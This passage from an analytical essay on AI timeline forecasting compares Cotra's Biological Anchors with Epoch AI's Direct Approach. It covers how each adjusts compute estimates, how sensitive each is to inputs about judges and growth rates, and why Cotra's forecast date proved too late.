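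*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* found that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data holds up well under various changes to the analysis. This gives only limited reassurance about the Direct Approach, because the best division depends on the ratio of the two exponents, whereas the elasticity depends on their absolute size. Halving both exponents would double the elasticity, but the advice would still be to scale model size and data in the same proportion.

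### Adjusting for the absence of transformative AI

Both methods initially assigned some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. The forecasters had to remove that probability, and they did so in different ways.

Cotra argued that if slightly more compute than existing models used were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least a model with a massive economic impact. DeepMind's AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million to train, and companies would have paid far more for a large profit. She therefore set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero, left the probability above 10^27 FLOP unchanged, and phased out the reduction evenly between them on a logarithmic scale. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each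 of the others'. She also considered these losses when weighting the anchors, which is one reason she gave the lifetime anchor only 5%.

The 10% probability below 10^27 FLOP is further evidence that model size matters as much as the horizon. Even with *H* at one second, the shortest value Biological Anchors allows, its central values for the other inputs give 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. The 10% must therefore come mostly from the possibility that a much smaller model would be enough, or that the model would need much less data.

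Barnett and Besiroglu considered assigning zero probability to all compute requirements below the largest training run, about 10^25 FLOP. They rejected this because the probability would then jump from zero to a substantial value at that point, but someone who has seen 10^25 FLOP fail to produce transformative AI should also doubt that 2 × 10^25 would succeed. They instead assumed that transformative AI could arrive at any moment, at a rate that rises with the compute in use.

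In Epoch AI's version, the rate is proportional to compute to the power 0.3, so ten times as much compute doubles it. The required compute is the amount at which one would expect one arrival a year. The history consists of eight years with training runs of 10^17 FLOP, two years at 10^23 and one year at 10^25. If the requirement is 10^25, the expected number of arrivals over this history is

$$8 \times (10^{-8})^{0.3} + 2 \times (10^{-2})^{0.3} + 1 \approx 0.03 + 0.50 + 1 = 1.53$$

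The chance that none occurred is *e*^(−1.53), or 22%. The same calculation gives 0.2% for a requirement of 10^23, 68% for 10^27 and 95% for 10^30. Multiplying the original probabilities by these figures almost eliminates the lowest requirements and leaves the highest nearly unchanged. For a bell curve with the spread calculated above, this removes about a seventh of the total probability. Rescaling the remainder to 100% gives a median roughly one order of magnitude higher than the original.

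The power of 0.3 is a choice and does not come from data. Barnett and Besiroglu admitted that they had no principled way to do the update.

Epoch AI also made an adjustment in the opposite direction, because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound and a forecast needs a central estimate. It moved every requirement closer to 10^25 FLOP, keeping 5/7 of the distance in orders of magnitude. A requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30, and one of 10^39 becomes 10^35. The polled medians imply 1.5 × 10^34 FLOP before this adjustment and about 4 × 10^31 after it.

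This also reduces the spread due to *k* and *s* from 7 orders of magnitude to 5, and the effective elasticity of *k* from 6.5 to about 4.7. The narrowing is hard to justify. Uncertainty about how far the true value lies below an upper bound is a reason to lower the estimate, but it does not reduce uncertainty about *k* or *s*. If anything, it should widen the distribution downward.

### If human judges are better than the poll assumed

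Better evidence about one input can change the estimate a great deal without making it much narrower. Suppose somebody measured *s* and found it to be 8, which is near the lower end of what the "Human or Not?" chat game suggests. Since better judges are harder to fool, the median compute rises by

$$6.5 \times \log_{10}\frac{53}{8} \approx 5.3\ \text{orders of magnitude}$$

or from 1.5 × 10^34 to about 3 × 10^39 FLOP. With the corrected elasticity of 5.6, the rise is 4.6 orders of magnitude.

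Measuring *s* exactly would remove the 44% of the variance that comes from *s*, but it would reduce the standard deviation only from 7 to 5.2 orders of magnitude, because *k* would be as uncertain as before. A value of 8 for *s* would not be very surprising, since the poll gave about a 12% chance that *s* was 8 or lower.

### From compute to dates

When affordable compute grows faster, the same uncertainty spans fewer years. At the 3.6-fold annual growth in Cotra's forecast, one standard deviation of uncertainty about *H* spans just over four years, and the 7 orders of magnitude from *k* and *s* span between twelve and thirteen. At the actual rate of about 10.7-fold, the first spans a little over two years and the second just under seven.

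The published dates are much further apart than this.

| Chance that transformative AI has arrived | Cotra, 2020 | Epoch AI's interactive model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2031 | 2025 |
| 50% | 2052 | 2029 |
| 90% | After 2100 | 2084 |

The delays at the 90% level are long because rapid growth eventually ends in both forecasts. Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's output, and assumed that hardware prices would stop falling after another six orders of magnitude. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would need more compute than her evolution anchor, and assumed that in that case it would not arrive this century.

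Epoch AI's model has similar limits. With its median settings, a training run can cost at most about 0.14% of world output. In 2023 that was $165 billion, roughly 2,700 times the cost of that year's largest run. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed by at most about 5.2 orders of magnitude. Together, higher spending and better algorithms can contribute about 8.6 orders of magnitude of growth, from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 to about 10^34. Any further growth has to come from better hardware or a larger economy.

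Convergence Analysis tested how far Epoch's median date moves when the two judge inputs change. It used a version of the interactive model with a median of 2033 and an 80% interval for *s* of 6.6 to 433. The compute increases in the table follow from the elasticity of 6.5, before the 5/7 adjustment.

| Change to the inputs | Rise in median compute (orders of magnitude) | Median date | Delay per order of magnitude |
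|---|---|---|---|
| *s* between 5 and 100 | 2.5 | 2039 | 2.4 years |
| *k* ten times as long | 6.5 | 2057 | 3.7 years |
| *s* between 2 and 5 | 8.0 | 2076 | 5.4 years |

The last column is approximate, because narrowing the interval for *s* also changes the shape of the distribution. But it shows the effect of the limits, since each further order of magnitude takes more time.

Changes that lowered the compute requirement made little difference, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis obtained was 2025. The model already excluded most requirements that existing training runs could meet, so the median could not move much earlier. Uncertainty about *k* and *s* therefore extends the forecast much further toward late dates than toward early ones.

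An older Python notebook from Epoch used somewhat different inputs and gave a median of 2054. The two versions of the same method differed by about as much as Epoch's and Cotra's forecasts did. The corrected scaling constants brought the notebook's median down to 2044, or to 2040 with the five outlying runs included.

Changing the growth assumptions can shift the date just as much, even if the compute requirement stays the same. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median, which was 2036 at the time, moved to 2065 with forecasts from superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and to 2052 with forecasts from experts.

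The superforecasters expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's default range was 2.2 to 5.6. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, ranging from about 2.8 to 4, of the actual rate for language models. All three are within Epoch's range and well above the superforecasters'.

### Why Cotra's date was too late

Cotra's forecast shows how much the growth rate matters. She put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, but the actual rate was 200%. Measured in orders of magnitude, that difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth. The 2026 review *What Happened With Bio Anchors* points out that the rest came from smaller errors in the same direction, such as not allowing for developers training their largest models for longer.

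Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times less, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, or efficiency had grown by 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers cannot directly optimize a system that nobody has built. This adjustment caused about 30% of her error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the other 70% came from relying on AlexNet, which was an easy target by 2019. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model.

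No horizon in Cotra's range could have offset the error. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP, close to the result for her central horizon, is 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Developers would reach it in about 22 years if training compute grew 3.6-fold per year, and in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. To save the same ten years by changing *H* alone, Cotra would have had to shorten it from 5 hours to about 0.06 seconds, far below her minimum of one second.

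The review also argues that the choice of anchors mattered little because the extreme ones cancel out. This is true of the center of the distribution, since the weighted average of all six anchors' medians, on a logarithmic scale, is about 10^34.5 FLOP, the same as the median of the medium-horizon anchor alone. But the review is wrong to add that the differences between the horizons hardly matter. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is nearly thirteen years at the growth rate Cotra expected and about seven years at the actual rate.

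Cotra let users vary her assumptions, but her model treated the growth rates as single values. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research criticized this two years after her report, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran the model with his own inputs and considered 2025 to 2040 the most likely period for transformative AI. The 2026 review suggests that a formal analysis using distributions for the growth rates might have shown that they were crucial. In 2025, John Crox made a similar correction to Tom Davidson's model, which extends Cotra's. Using growth rates measured between 2020 and 2025 moved the model's forecast from 2043 to 2030.
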